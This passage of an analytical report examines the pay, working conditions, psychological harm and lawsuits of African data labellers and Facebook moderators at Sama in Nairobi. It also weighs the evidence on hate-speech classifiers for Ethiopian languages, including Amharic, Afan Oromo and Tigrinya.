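Muldoon and colleagues visited Sama's offices in Kenya and Uganda in April and May 2023. One payslip from Kenya showed a basic salary of 23,805 shillings, below Sama's own living wage for the previous year. Most workers had contracts of one or three months and could be left "on the bench" without pay between projects. Some stayed late or came in on Saturdays, unpaid, to meet their targets. Workers also said that Sama was one of the better employers in the industry, and a senior manager estimated its wages at 10–15% above the market rate.

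The visit was part of the work of Fairwork, a research project that scores employers out of ten on pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. Sama at first earned no points. It then promised 24 changes, and its score for 2023 rose to five. In Fairwork (2025), a follow-up assessment, it scored three:

| Area | 2023 | 2025 | What Fairwork found in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 2 | 1 | Above the legal minimum and on time, but not a living wage for a family |
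| Conditions | 2 | 1 | Better rules on overtime and safety, but no paid leave or health insurance for casual workers |
| Contracts | 1 | 1 | Contracts now lasted as long as projects, but none was permanent |
| Management | 0 | 0 | An end to screen monitoring, but continued reports of bullying and favouritism |
| Representation | 0 | 0 | A written right to join a union, but no recognised union |

The lower score does not mean conditions had worsened. In 2023, Fairwork gave points for some promises, while in 2025 it counted only changes that Sama had made, and it could not confirm seven of the 24. It also withholds a point when evidence is missing, so a missing point does not prove a violation. Sama arranged most of the interviews in 2023. In 2025, it did not give Fairwork access to its offices or approve a survey of all staff, so the researchers found 32 workers through unions, other contacts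 and social media. People with complaints may have been more likely to come forward.

In August 2025, Sama raised its lowest salary in Kenya to 30,805 shillings ($238) a month, or about $1.22 an hour for the 45-hour week that Muldoon and colleagues describe. The new salary was 47% higher in shillings than the agents' basic salary on the OpenAI project, before allowing for inflation. Fairwork did not accept it as a living wage because Sama's calculation left out the cost of food for a worker's dependants. Workers in both countries told Fairwork that they lived "hand to mouth", and some relied on loans.

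Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reported in April that Sama had tried and failed to keep Meta's work. Fairwork had counted just over 3,000 Sama workers in Kenya, so the loss of one client eliminated about a third of those jobs. In November, Sama told creditors that it was closing down and selling its assets, and blamed lawsuits (Perrigo, 2026, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*).

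Sama had presented itself as a first step towards better work. In *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit*, Vota (2026) recalls Sama's claims that workers' incomes quadrupled after four years and that it wanted workers to move on within two years. In 2023, managers told Muldoon and colleagues that people often stayed for more than five years. The company had placed few workers in better-paid jobs elsewhere and had stopped surveying former staff.

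### Minimum rates and pay by language

Some Kenyan annotators now bargain as a group. The Data Labelers Association, based in Nairobi, had 800 members in October 2025 and was planning a code of conduct, according to *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain* (Rojas, AFP, 2025). The code would require an employment contract with fair pay, breaks, freedom of association, and psychological support for people who see harmful content. The association also wants an end to strict non-disclosure agreements, its secretary general, Michael Geoffrey Asia, said in *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026). Kenya has no law specifically on data annotation, so the code would depend on companies agreeing to it.

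Rojas asked AI companies what they require of their contractors, and only Anthropic gave a figure, at least $16 an hour for data labellers. That is at least eight times what Perrigo found workers taking home on the OpenAI project, and more than the hourly rate OpenAI paid Sama. OpenAI said it had strict rules on fair compensation. Scale AI, a large supplier of labelled data, said it paid at least the minimum wage in each country where it operates. Google said it audits its contractors, while Microsoft and Meta declined to discuss their relationships with Scale AI. Anthropic's figure is the easiest to check against a payslip, but it is the company's own statement and does not show how many of its annotators live in low-wage countries.

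Good evidence on pay by language is scarce. Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, advertised work for experts in biology, Malay and coding in Spanish at $30 to $50 an hour. This suggests that work in a less common language can pay as much as work in a scientific specialism, though the advert gave no separate rate for Malay. Advertised rates can overstate earnings. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* quotes a language worker in Portugal who estimated their real pay at Outlier at about $4 an hour after counting unpaid training and meetings. A worker in the United States estimated theirs at less than $5. These individual estimates don't show that Outlier pays less for Portuguese than for English.

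A fair comparison would need pay rates for the same task in several languages, for workers in the same country. Without those rates, the effect of language on pay can't be separated from the effect of local wages. Annotators who read Somali are hard for AI companies to find, which should raise their pay, but they may live in a city where many people would accept $2 an hour.

### Whether better pay gives better labels

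The research on this project doesn't establish whether pay affects the accuracy of labels. Markov and colleagues measured label quality and attributed it to instructions, training sessions and audits, without examining pay. Muldoon and colleagues and Fairwork examined pay but not the accuracy of the work. Researchers could test the effect directly by giving similar annotators the same passages at different rates of pay and having auditors check the labels.

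Higher pay may improve the labels somewhat. Sama's agents earned commission for both speed and accuracy, and a worker who needs the money may hurry through long passages. Short contracts can also waste training, because an annotator who has learned to handle borderline cases may be gone before the next project. But higher pay would not help annotators recognise slurs they have never heard, and it might have little effect if the quota stayed at two minutes a passage. For a language with few annotators, the clearest benefit may be that more people who can read it take the job and stay.

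## Ethiopian and other African moderators working for Meta in Nairobi

The passages that Sama's workers labelled for OpenAI were almost certainly in English. For its work with Meta, the owner of Facebook, Sama hired people in Nairobi for the African languages they spoke. Sama's office there was Meta's first content review centre in sub-Saharan Africa, according to Nothias, a researcher at New York University. Hellerstein (2023) reports in *In Nairobi’s Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* that the office provided most of Facebook's moderation for the continent.

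### Recruitment by language

Kenya has few speakers of Tigrinya, Hausa or Zulu, so Sama recruited moderators in other countries and among migrants and refugees already in Nairobi. The moderators came from Ethiopia, Somalia, South Africa and elsewhere.

Dinika's *The Human Cost Of Our AI-Driven Future* describes several of these moderators. Botlhokwa Ranta came from a township in South Africa and reviewed posts about sexual violence, xenophobia and racism, mostly from South Africa and Nigeria. In February 2021, Ethiopian and Eritrean forces attacked Abrha's town in Tigray, a region of northern Ethiopia, and he fled to Nairobi at 26. Sama hired him because it needed people fluent in Tigrinya, the main language of Tigray, and Amharic, the working language of Ethiopia's federal government. Most of the posts he reviewed came from the war he had fled.

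Sama did not always match moderators to languages. A Kenyan moderator told a court that on his first day he watched a video of members of Boko Haram, a Nigerian armed group, killing five bound men, and that he later reviewed videos from the Tigray war (Muthoni, 2026, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*). Someone who knows no Nigerian or Ethiopian language can recognize a killing in a video but may not be able to tell whether the caption was written to mourn the dead or to call for more deaths.

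Some moderators say they did not know what the job involved. Sama recruited Daniel Motaung from South Africa in 2019. He claims in legal filings that Sama's adverts used terms such as "call centre agents" and did not warn of disturbing material, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta & Sama lawsuit (re poor working conditions & human trafficking, Kenya)*. The Kenyan moderator also said nobody had warned him at his interview. Sama has rejected claims that its recruitment was opaque, Mersie (2022) reported for Reuters.

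### A working day

Abrha worked eight hours a day, five days a week. Moderators left their phones in lockers and had one hour a day for meals, stretching and the toilet. Dinika writes that any extra break time was added to their shifts. Software and cameras tracked what they did, and supervisors watched their faces for reactions to the material.

Hellerstein interviewed another Ethiopian moderator, a 27-year-old former university teacher whom she calls Wabe. He had 60 to 70 seconds for each photo or video. At that pace, a moderator who worked for seven of the eight hours would make 360 to 420 decisions a day. Dinika gives a much higher rate of hundreds of items an hour, which would leave less than 20 seconds for each. Even Wabe had only about half as much time per item as Sama's labellers on the OpenAI project had under a quota of 250 passages.

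A minute is very little time to watch a video, read the text around it and work out who is threatening whom. A moderator who knows the place and its politics can do this much faster than an outsider, so tight time limits make local knowledge more valuable.

### Moderators with a stake in the war

Abrha spent his days reading hatred directed at Tigrayans. He dreaded that the next dead body he saw would be his father's or that the next rape victim would be his sister, and one day he came across his cousin's body.

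In January 2022, only a few weeks after Wabe started work as a moderator, Facebook's system sent him a video of a massacre in Ethiopia. He recognised friends he had grown up with. He asked his supervisor for a five-minute break and she refused, so he walked out of the building and cried for 20 minutes.

These are the moderators' own accounts, but recruiting by language makes such encounters more likely. A moderator hired for his Tigrinya will mostly see posts from places where people speak it, including his home town. He is more likely to know someone in the pictures when the language has fewer speakers.

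Abrha's life gave him the knowledge that Meta needed, but it also made the work painful and strained his judgement. He asked himself how he could stay neutral in a war against his own people, and how he could label posts as hate speech when Tigrayans had written them in retaliation. If a moderator in his position lets such posts through, he misses harmful content. If he tries too hard to be fair, he may remove angry but harmless posts by Tigrayans. A moderator with relatives on the other side might make the opposite mistakes.

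A majority vote would not remove such bias if everyone on the panel had the same loyalties. A neutral panel would have been hard to find for Tigrinya, because most of its speakers live in Tigray or in Eritrea, whose army fought against the Tigrayan forces.

Meta and Sama could have spared these moderators some of the images without losing their knowledge. A person who reads no Tigrinya can often judge whether a video is too graphic for Facebook, so Tigrinya speakers could have concentrated on captions, comments and speech. They would still have had to see some of the worst videos, because a post that condemns a killing can contain the same pictures as one that celebrates it.

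### Work permits and secrecy

Moderators could leave, but for many this was hard. Wabe said he had suffered imprisonment and torture in Ethiopia and could not go back. Dozens of his colleagues were migrants or refugees in similar circumstances. Ranta said that when she returned to work after her sister's death, her manager would not move her to less distressing posts, although there was an opening.

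Foreign moderators in Kenya who lose their jobs may also lose the right to stay. Nothias writes that when Meta closed the operation at Sama in 2023, many moderators no longer had work permits. Abrha could not find another job in Nairobi and eventually returned to Tigray, where conditions were still precarious. In Germany, Dinika found moderators who reviewed content from their home countries and feared that dismissal would lead to deportation.

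Secrecy agreements made it harder for workers to complain. Dinika writes that they had to sign the agreements as part of their contracts, and that many still feared legal action after they left. The Aapti Institute wrote *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026) for GIZ, Germany's state-owned development agency. The report draws on consultations with labour organisers, researchers and journalists in Africa and Asia, who said that secrecy agreements discouraged workers from talking about their health as well as their working conditions. Such agreements can also hide moderation errors, because a moderator who thinks that Facebook's rules misjudge a Tigrinya insult can tell a manager but not a linguist or a journalist.

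### The medical evidence

In December 2024, the Washington Examiner's *At least 140 Kenyans sue Meta over practices that caused ‘severe PTSD’* reported that doctors had diagnosed severe post-traumatic stress disorder and other mental disorders in more than 140 of about 190 former moderators who were suing Meta and Sama. Despite the headline, the claimants came from several countries.

News Central's *Former Facebook Moderators in Kenya Sue Over Mental Health* reports on a statement that a Dr Kanyanya made for the case. He said many of the moderators were still in a precarious emotional state when they were examined, about a year after they had stopped the work. He added that many were young, came from marginalised areas and were unprepared for what they would see.

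A medical diagnosis is stronger evidence than a worker's own description of distress, and illness a year later is more than a passing reaction. But the moderators who sued may be those whom the job hurt most. More than 200 moderators lost their jobs when the operation closed. If the number was 220, and everyone without a reported diagnosis was well, including all those who did not sue, the rate of illness would still be 64%. So if the diagnoses are correct, the rate can't be explained only by who chose to sue.

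It is much harder to say how much of the illness the work caused, because there was no comparison group. Abrha had fled an attack on his town and spent months not knowing whether his family was alive. People with such histories often have post-traumatic stress disorder without ever moderating a post. By the time of the examinations, the moderators had also lost their jobs, and some had lost their permits. The claimants also knew a diagnosis would support their case, which could have led some to overstate their symptoms.

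A useful comparison group would be refugees from the same places who had labelled harmless images for Sama. Doctors could also have examined moderators before they started and again after a year. Without such data, the best available check would be to compare claimants from war zones with those who grew up in peaceful parts of Kenya. Individual accounts suggest that claimants from peaceful areas suffered too. Kings, a Kenyan from the Nairobi slum of Kibera, told Dinika that after reviewing child sexual abuse material he saw the images whenever he closed his eyes, and that his marriage broke down.

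The companies would still be responsible even if the moderators had earlier trauma. If refugees are more vulnerable to such images, a firm that hires them for their knowledge of a war has more reason to protect them.

GIZ's report lists anxiety, insomnia, chronic fatigue, eye strain, back pain and hair loss among the complaints of moderators and other data workers, but gives no rates of illness. It also describes targets that could make these problems worse. Some workers must reach 98% or 99% accuracy or risk losing their jobs or having to work extra hours. Workers whose performance falls below thresholds set by software can lose bonuses that make up 50% to 70% of their pay. To keep up, they skip breaks and delay meals.

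Accuracy here presumably means agreement with an auditor. Careful native speakers often disagree, as they did about sexism in the Arabic comments. A 98% target therefore rewards moderators for predicting the auditor's answer, even when they understand the post better than the auditor.

### Which protections could help

Meta told Dinika that it required its contractors to provide on-site support from trained practitioners at all hours, an on-call service and private health care from the first day of employment. It said it also offered technical ways to limit exposure to graphic material. Workers dispute how well this worked. Kings said the counsellors could not deal with trauma as deep as his. Ranta said that contributions to her health insurance had stopped while deductions from her pay continued. Moderators said in court papers that their medical cover was 50,000 shillings (about $390) or,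 for some, 75,000.

The evidence that these protections prevent illness is much weaker than the evidence that moderators fall ill. Dinika's proposals, based on interviews, are plausible but untested. One is to limit moderators' exposure to distressing material, similar to the radiation limits for nuclear workers. A video of extreme violence would count more toward the limit than a spam post, and moderators would rotate between distressing and harmless material.

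Such a limit is hardest to keep in a language with few moderators. Suppose 400 graphic posts in Tigrinya arrive in a day and each takes 65 seconds to review. One moderator could review them all in a little over seven hours, but with a limit of two hours a day per person, the work would require four moderators. A company with one Tigrinya speaker on the shift would have to hire three more, leave posts up for longer or ignore the limit.

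Breaks are easier to provide, but a fixed break an hour later doesn't help a moderator who has just seen a dead friend. Wabe needed to stop at once. Moderators at Sama may also have been getting less rest over time. In documents that workers filed in a 2026 case, a seven-hour schedule included a 46-minute break and 28 minutes for well-being. Working hours then rose to eight hours and 26 minutes, and the break fell to 30 minutes.

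Software that blurs images until the moderator chooses to look more closely should reduce exposure, since an outline is often enough to recognise a corpse. It might also make someone like Abrha less likely to see a relative without warning. It would not help with written threats or the sound of a video, and moderators would still need a clear picture to identify a uniform or a place.

Dinika also proposes regular sessions with trauma specialists who speak the workers' languages, and therapy that continues after the job ends. There is a good case for making counsellors independent of the employer, because a refugee whose permit depends on the job may not admit to a company counsellor that he can no longer do it. Kauna Ibrahim Malgwi, a clinical psychologist and former content moderator, designed a mental health programme for data workers with the Data Workers' Inquiry, a project in which workers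 study their own workplaces.

Meta may already have some of the data for a better study. According to Motaung's lawyers, Meta's software tracked the screen time of Sama's staff. Researchers could compare such records with moderators' later health to see whether those with more screen time were more likely to fall ill.

### The lawsuits

Former workers at the Nairobi office have brought three groups of claims. No court has yet tried the allegations.

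| Start of the case | Claimants | Main allegations | Latest development |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | Daniel Motaung, for a group | Human trafficking, union-busting, poor mental health support | Court postponed a ruling in February 2026 |
| March 2023 | More than 180 moderators | Unfair dismissal, blacklisting, psychological harm | Appeal court allowed the case to proceed in September 2024 |
| Reported in August 2026 | 30 data workers | Forced labour, abusive secrecy agreements | New claim |

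Sama dismissed Motaung in 2019, after he tried to organise more than 100 colleagues, and said he had bullied and coerced them. Doctors later diagnosed him with post-traumatic stress disorder and severe depression. He asked the court for compensation, an independent human rights audit and protection for union members. He also wanted outsourced moderators to have the same pay scale and health care as Meta's own employees.

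Sama called Motaung's allegations "inaccurate and disappointing". Meta told Reuters that it required its partners to provide industry-leading pay, benefits and support, and commissioned regular independent audits. In court, Meta argued that it had never employed Motaung and that Kenyan courts could not hear a case against a company not registered in Kenya. His lawyers replied that Sama's staff worked in Facebook's own systems and cooperated closely with Meta. The companies' lawyers also asked the court to stop him from speaking to the press, and about 80 non-profit organisations supported him.

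In February 2023, the employment court refused to remove Meta from the case, partly because Meta earns advertising revenue in Kenya. Meta challenged the ruling, and the parties spent almost a year on questions such as how to serve court papers abroad. More than four years after Motaung sued, the case had not reached trial.

The second case began after the moderation operation closed. Over 200 people lost their jobs, among them moderators who worked in Hausa and Zulu, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Meta gave the work to Majorel, a Luxembourg outsourcing firm. The number of moderators challenging their dismissal grew from 43 to more than 180. They allege that Meta told Majorel not to hire anyone who had worked for Sama. Meta again replied that it was not their employer and that the court had no jurisdiction.

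Early in the case, a judge disagreed and called Meta the moderators' "true employer", in part because they used its software to review posts. In June 2023, the court ordered Sama to keep paying the moderators and Meta to provide them with medical and psychological care. Settlement talks collapsed in October, when the moderators' lawyers accused Meta of stalling. A speaker in a Tech Policy Press discussion accused the companies of violating the court's orders, but in December the court declined to hold Meta in contempt. Facebook had settled with moderators in the United States in 2020.

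In September 2024, Kenya's Court of Appeal dismissed Meta's appeals in both cases. The ruling requires Meta to answer the claims in Kenya but does not establish that they are true. Meta, Sama and Majorel deny the claims in the second case and say that professionals looked after the moderators' mental health.

Reports differ widely on the amount claimed. Hellerstein gives $1.6 billion for the second case, but Nothias gives that figure for a separate case over posts about Ethiopia. News Central lists claims of 20 million shillings per person for forced labour, 50 million for mental distress and 10 million for discrimination. For 185 people, these total 14.8 billion shillings, or about $115 million.

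The 30 workers in the newest case labelled data to train AI, including recordings from Meta's camera-equipped Ray-Ban glasses. One says that everything he saw on his first day was sexual, and that when he protested he received a secrecy agreement to sign. He also alleges that he had to sort sexual and violent material involving children aged 13 to 18. Another document in the case required departing staff to stay silent for five years. In March 2026, after a news story about the work appeared, Sama told employees not to comment to journalists, insisting that its work for Meta required confidentiality.

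The workers want the court to declare the secrecy agreements void and award each of them 100 million shillings. Muthoni puts the total at 3.6 billion, although 30 claims of that size would come to 3 billion.

In November 2026, Kenya's High Court was due to hear Meta's objections to new evidence in the case over posts about Ethiopia (Gathimba, 2026, *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*). That month, The Oversight Lab, a group that works on technology and human rights in Africa, called for compensation for data workers and tighter regulation of outsourcing (Ngugi, 2026, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*).

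### The bill on outsourcing

Two months after the Court of Appeal's ruling, Kenya's Senate majority leader, Aaron Cheruiyot, introduced *The Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2024* (Mzalendo, 2024), which would change who is responsible for outsourced workers.

Clause 10 would extend the definition of "employee" to people who work for outsourcing firms, remotely or on site. Clause 12 would do the same in the law on occupational safety but would add no rules on psychological harm. Clause 11, the most disputed, would make an outsourcing firm responsible for any claim an employee raises in relation to the contract of service. The firm could not defend itself by arguing that its client had benefited from the work.

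Clause 11 would make outsourcing firms easier to sue, but President William Ruto presented the change as protection for Sama. At a public meeting in December 2024, he told the firm that "nobody will take you to court again on any matter". TechCabal's *Kenya proposes new law to hold outsourcing firms liable for employee claims* cites a lawyer's concern that the clause could deter outsourcing firms from coming to Kenya.

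Perrigo (2024), in *Kenya's President Wades Into Meta Lawsuits*, interprets the bill as protecting clients such as Meta and OpenAI. SOMO, a Dutch organisation that studies multinational companies, reaches the same conclusion in *Kenya*. The bill would probably have this effect, although clause 11 does not expressly bar claims against clients. If the outsourcing firm is responsible for every claim about the contract, a client can argue that the worker has sued the wrong company. A court would have to decide whether both companies could be liable.

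There is good evidence that industry asked for the change, but not that Meta did. Cheruiyot said "industry players" had described the change as their request to the country, and that it would help create jobs for young people. *Inside Kenya's Hidden Deals with Big Tech* (Atieno, Chukunzira and Saba, 2026) says the outsourcing company took its problem to the President. Workers alleged in a High Court petition that both Meta and Sama had lobbied for the bill. Meta said it had not advocated for the changes.

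The Senate passed the bill in August 2025. Workers' groups said that senators had ignored four sets of proposed amendments, according to Nation's *Kenyan draft law sparks outrage for shielding tech companies from lawsuits* (2025). In June 2026, the High Court dismissed a challenge by 36 digital workers as premature because the bill was not yet law. Kipruto (2026) reports in *How a new bill could deny gig workers employee protections* that the bill was at its second reading in the National Assembly in July.

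Mercy Mutemi, the lead lawyer in the cases against Meta, does not expect the bill to stop them, because they rely on constitutional rights as well as employment law. Future moderators could be in a weaker position. Sama announced its closure in November 2026, and a moderator who can sue only the outsourcing firm may win against a company that has no money to pay. The client can also move its work elsewhere. SOMO cites a media investigation that found Meta's moderation had moved to Ghana. A Tigrayan refugee in Nairobi would have to move across the continent and get a new permit to follow that work.

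## Detecting hate speech in the languages of Ethiopia's war

The moderators in Nairobi could remove only the posts that reached them, mostly those that users had reported or software had flagged. During the 2020 to 2022 war between Ethiopia's federal government and forces from Tigray, that software needed to work in at least Amharic, Tigrinya and Afan Oromo (or Oromo). Afan Oromo has the most first-language speakers in the country, and Tigrinya has about 10 million speakers, mainly in Eritrea and Ethiopia.

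Meta has not published how much hate speech Facebook misses in any of these languages, so the evidence is indirect. The firmest evidence is Facebook's own documents, which record that it had no hate speech classifier for Amharic or Oromo in 2020. The best measurements of accuracy come from two studies of classifiers other than Facebook's. *From Detection to Counterspeech* (Chala, 2026) tested three on 838 posts in Amharic and Oromo, and *A Multi-Task Benchmark for Abusive Language Detection in Low-Resource Settings* (Gaim, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested several on Tigrinya comments. A campaign group tested Facebook's own systems, but with only 14 advertisements. The weakest evidence about detection comes from a lawsuit over a killing in 2021, because no court has yet tried the facts.

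### Gaps that Facebook recorded

In 2021, Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, disclosed internal documents to the US Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Reuters described them that October in an article that TechCentral republished. According to one document, Facebook had no classifier in 2020 for hate speech in Amharic or Oromo, or for misinformation in Burmese, the main language of Myanmar. An employee who reviewed the company's methods that year reported "significant gaps" in countries at risk of violence, especially Myanmar and Ethiopia.

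By then Facebook had already faced a similar problem in Myanmar, where United Nations investigators said in 2018 that people had used it widely to spread hatred of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, during a campaign of killings and expulsions. A former employee told Reuters that the company then hired more staff for vulnerable countries. In Ethiopia, Facebook translated its rules into Amharic and Oromo only after the riots that followed the murder of the Oromo singer Hachalu Hundessa in 2020, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Facebook's Content Moderation Failures in Ethiopia*. Facebook classed the country as "at risk" in 2021, after the war had begun.

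The gaps in Afghanistan were more basic. The Associated Press reported in *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism*, carried by MPR News, that Facebook had no list of Afghan slurs from which to build a filter and had not translated its pages on hate speech into Dari or Pashto, the two main languages. Such gaps make each other worse. Without a classifier, a platform depends on reports from users, but people are less likely to report a post when they can't read the rules. With fewer reports, moderators make fewer decisions, which leaves fewer labels for training a classifier.

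Facebook did not deny the 2020 gap, but its spokeswoman, Mavis Jones, told Reuters that it now had technology to detect hate speech in Oromo and Amharic. The company said it had hired people over the previous two years to review posts in Burmese and in four languages spoken in Ethiopia: Amharic, Oromo, Tigrinya and Somali. It decided where to use AI based on the size of the market and the risks in the country. It would not say how many countries lacked a working hate speech classifier, or whether it required a minimum number of moderators for any language.

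In that reply, Facebook mentioned reviewers for Tigrinya but no classifier. This fits Haugen's account, which Chala cites, that the company's hate speech classifiers covered only two of Ethiopia's six most widely spoken languages. Facebook employees wanted to use "network-based moderation" in countries such as Ethiopia. This method detects patterns that resemble earlier violations and requires little knowledge of the language. It could therefore reduce the need for annotators, but the company has said little about how well it works.

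The documents are strong evidence about 2020 because employees wrote them for internal use and Facebook responded that it had since filled the gaps. They can't show whether the new classifiers worked well.

### Fourteen advertisements

In 2022 the campaign group Global Witness tested Facebook's detection of hate speech in Amharic, working with the legal non-profit Foxglove and the independent researcher Dagim Afework Mekonnen. The team chose 12 of the worst examples posted on Facebook, according to Global Witness' *‘Now is the time to kill’*. Equal numbers attacked the Amhara, the Oromo and the Tigrayans. Some called directly for people to be killed or starved, and others compared them to animals. The team submitted each text as an image advertisement, with the words on a plain background, and scheduled the advertisements for a future date so that it could delete them before anyone saw them.

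Facebook approved all 12 advertisements. When Global Witness told the company, a spokesperson said they "shouldn't have been approved in the first place". A week later the team submitted two more real examples, and Facebook approved both within hours. Meta said it had invested heavily in staff with local expertise and in detection in Amharic, that both machines and people make mistakes, and that it can review advertisements again after they go live.

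The sample was small, but all 14 advertisements passed, which is enough to rule out good detection of advertisements like these. If Facebook caught one in five such advertisements, the chance of all 14 passing would be about 4%. The examples were also easy to recognize for anyone who reads Amharic. They contained no coded language, and people had already reported all of them to Facebook as posts.

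Global Witness's test of Facebook advertisements doesn't establish how well the company detects hate in ordinary posts. Global Witness argues that detection there must be even worse, because Facebook says it holds advertisements to a stricter standard. But a stricter rule doesn't guarantee better detection, and Facebook may check advertisements with different software or staff. The words in the test advertisements were inside images, so a classifier that reads only typed text would have missed them. Users can also report ordinary posts, while these advertisements never had an audience. And since the team submitted no harmless advertisements, we can't tell whether the system was bad at judging Amharic or approved almost everything.

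The history of the 12 examples is more direct evidence of how Facebook handled posts. Groups that document hate speech in Ethiopia had reported all 12, and seven had disappeared by the time of the test. Facebook therefore seems to have responded to reports better than it screened advertisements, but it left up five posts that Global Witness considered among the worst it could find. Global Witness had found a similar failure in Burmese earlier that year.

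### Three classifiers and 838 posts

Chala wanted to know how well publicly available classifiers would perform on Ethiopian posts outside their training data. He collected 951 posts in Amharic and Afan Oromo from public pages on Facebook, X and TikTok. Political activists, influencers and ordinary users had posted them between 2020 and 2025, a period that included the Tigray war, Hachalu's murder, the Covid-19 pandemic and conflicts in the Amhara and Oromia regions.

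Two annotators labelled each post independently. The main labels were "hate", "neutral" and "counterspeech" (replies that challenge or correct hate speech). After the annotators settled their differences, Chala removed the posts he could not classify as either hate or not hate. This left 470 posts in Amharic and 368 in Afan Oromo, and 597 of these 838 posts were hateful. His article gives no details of the annotators' ethnic or political backgrounds, which matter in a conflict where the two sides disagree about what counts as hate.

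*From Detection to Counterspeech* reports a kappa of 0.971, which is close to perfect agreement between annotators. But according to its supplement, that figure leaves out 168 posts that at least one annotator had labelled as ambiguous or as misinformation, the posts a moderator would find hardest. On all 951 posts, with all six labels, kappa was 0.786, which is still good agreement.

The classifiers differed in how much they had to do with Ethiopia:

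- Perspective API is a Google service that scores how toxic a comment is. It supports neither language.
- AfroXLMR is a language model for African languages. Chala trained it to detect hate on the Amharic tweets that Muhammad and colleagues had collected.
- Amharic mBERT is a hate speech classifier for Amharic alone.

Perspective rejected every post in its original language. Chala points out that a platform relying on such a tool would find no violations, so its statistics would look the same as if there were no hate speech. He then gave Perspective human translations into English, and it returned scores for 687 of the 838.

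| Classifier | Language | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective, on translations | Amharic | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Perspective, on translations | Afan Oromo | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| AfroXLMR | Amharic | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| AfroXLMR | Afan Oromo | 0.94 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Amharic mBERT | Amharic | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.68 |

The F1 scores are a poor guide here because most of the posts were hateful. Flagging every Amharic post would give an F1 of 0.83, higher than any of the classifiers achieved. Recall is more informative. AfroXLMR, the best of the three on Amharic, missed 119 of 331 hateful posts, and Amharic mBERT missed 147. Amharic mBERT's developers had reported an F1 of 0.92 on data like its training data, but its F1 was 24 points lower on these posts, which came from elsewhere.

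Perspective flagged only 52 of the 502 hateful posts it scored. This may be partly because Chala used its toxicity score, and a calm proposal to drive out an ethnic group can be hateful without being rude. He also counted a post as flagged only if it scored at least 0.5, and a lower threshold would have found more. But a platform would have to use machine translation, which is likely to be worse than the study's human translations. Chala describes an Afan Oromo post that Facebook translated so badly that an English reader could not tell whether the writer was attacking a group, defending it or reporting an attack.

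### Why Afan Oromo scored so low

AfroXLMR detected 64% of the hateful posts in Amharic but only 17% of those in Afan Oromo. Chala attributes the gap to a lack of data and mistakenly writes that AfriHate has no training data for Afan Oromo. AfriHate has 3,517 training tweets in Afan Oromo, slightly more than in Amharic, and a model that Muhammad and colleagues trained on them did about as well as their Amharic model.

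The classifier that scored 0.29 had therefore learned about hate speech only from Amharic examples. It was tested on Afan Oromo, which has different words and uses the Latin alphabet instead of Amharic's Ethiopic script. The result is good evidence that labels in one Ethiopian language can't replace labels in another, even with a model built for African languages. But it doesn't rule out detecting hate speech in Afan Oromo with existing data. A fairer test would be to train the same model on the Oromo tweets and run it on Chala's 368 posts. Until someone does this, we don't know how much of the gap would remain.

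### False alarms and counterspeech

Chala concludes that the main fault of all three classifiers is missing harmful posts rather than over-flagging. This holds within his sample, where AfroXLMR missed 36% of the hateful Amharic posts and wrongly flagged 14% of the others (20 of 139).

The high precision in the table depends on a sample in which seven out of ten posts were hateful. Most posts on a real platform are harmless, so no platform should expect to match it. If 50 of every 1,000 posts were hateful and AfroXLMR made errors at the same rates, it would find 32 of the 50 but also flag about 137 harmless posts, so fewer than one flag in five would be right. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because a remark about football is easier to recognise as harmless than the political posts in the sample.

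The classifiers also wrongly flagged people who were arguing against hatred. In Amharic, 17 of AfroXLMR's 20 false alarms were counterspeech, as were 20 of Amharic mBERT's 29. A reply that condemns a threat often repeats its words, and a classifier trained to recognise those words may fail to distinguish the condemnation from the threat.

Chala also interviewed 20 Ethiopian fact-checkers and counter-speakers, who described the same problem on the platforms themselves. Henok, who runs a fact-checking page on TikTok, said the system seemed to detect "the sensitive words but not the purpose of the post". Meron, who volunteered as a fact-checker on Facebook during the war, sometimes avoids a phrase even when she needs to discuss it. These interviews help identify a type of error, but they can't show how common it is. The interviewees also could not see whether software, a moderator or a wave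 of complaints had caused a removal.

Interviewees said political groups report their opponents' posts in large numbers, whether or not the posts break the rules. If a platform treats these reports as evidence of harm, or trains a classifier on the resulting removals, the group with the most organised supporters will influence what the classifier learns. Labels from paid annotators are harder to manipulate this way, although the annotators may have loyalties too.

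The study has other limits. Chala picked the posts for their relevance, so they don't represent what Ethiopians write online. The dataset doesn't record which platform each post came from, so he can't compare platforms. He also masked explicit slurs to avoid spreading them, which probably lowered recall because slurs are often a classifier's clearest sign of hate speech. Most importantly, Facebook, X and TikTok aren't known to use any of the three classifiers for these languages, so Meta, for example, could have a much better Amharic classifier or a worse one.

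### Abusive comments in Tigrinya

Chala's audit did not cover Tigrinya. The most detailed evidence on that language comes from Gaim and colleagues, who labelled 13,717 comments from YouTube, which is more popular than Twitter among Tigrinya speakers.

They began with 4.1 million comments from 52 channels. They trained a simple model on the comments to learn which words appear in similar contexts, because a fixed list of insults would have found the same few words repeatedly. They chose a small set of words by hand, including insults, party names and religious terms, then used the model to find related words and repeated the search twice, which produced 8,728 words. They then selected 15,000 comments containing those words and added 5,000 at random. Of the comments that annotators labelled, 65.2% of those selected by word were abusive, compared with 14.3% of the random ones.

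Spelling was another difficulty, because users spell Tigrinya however they like when they type it in Latin letters instead of the Ge'ez (Ethiopic) script. About 64% of the Tigrinya comments contained text in Latin letters. The team made sure that 30% of the labelled set was in Latin letters or a mixture of the two scripts. Muhammad and colleagues list only the Ethiopic script for their Tigrinya tweets, so a classifier trained on those tweets might miss much of what people type.

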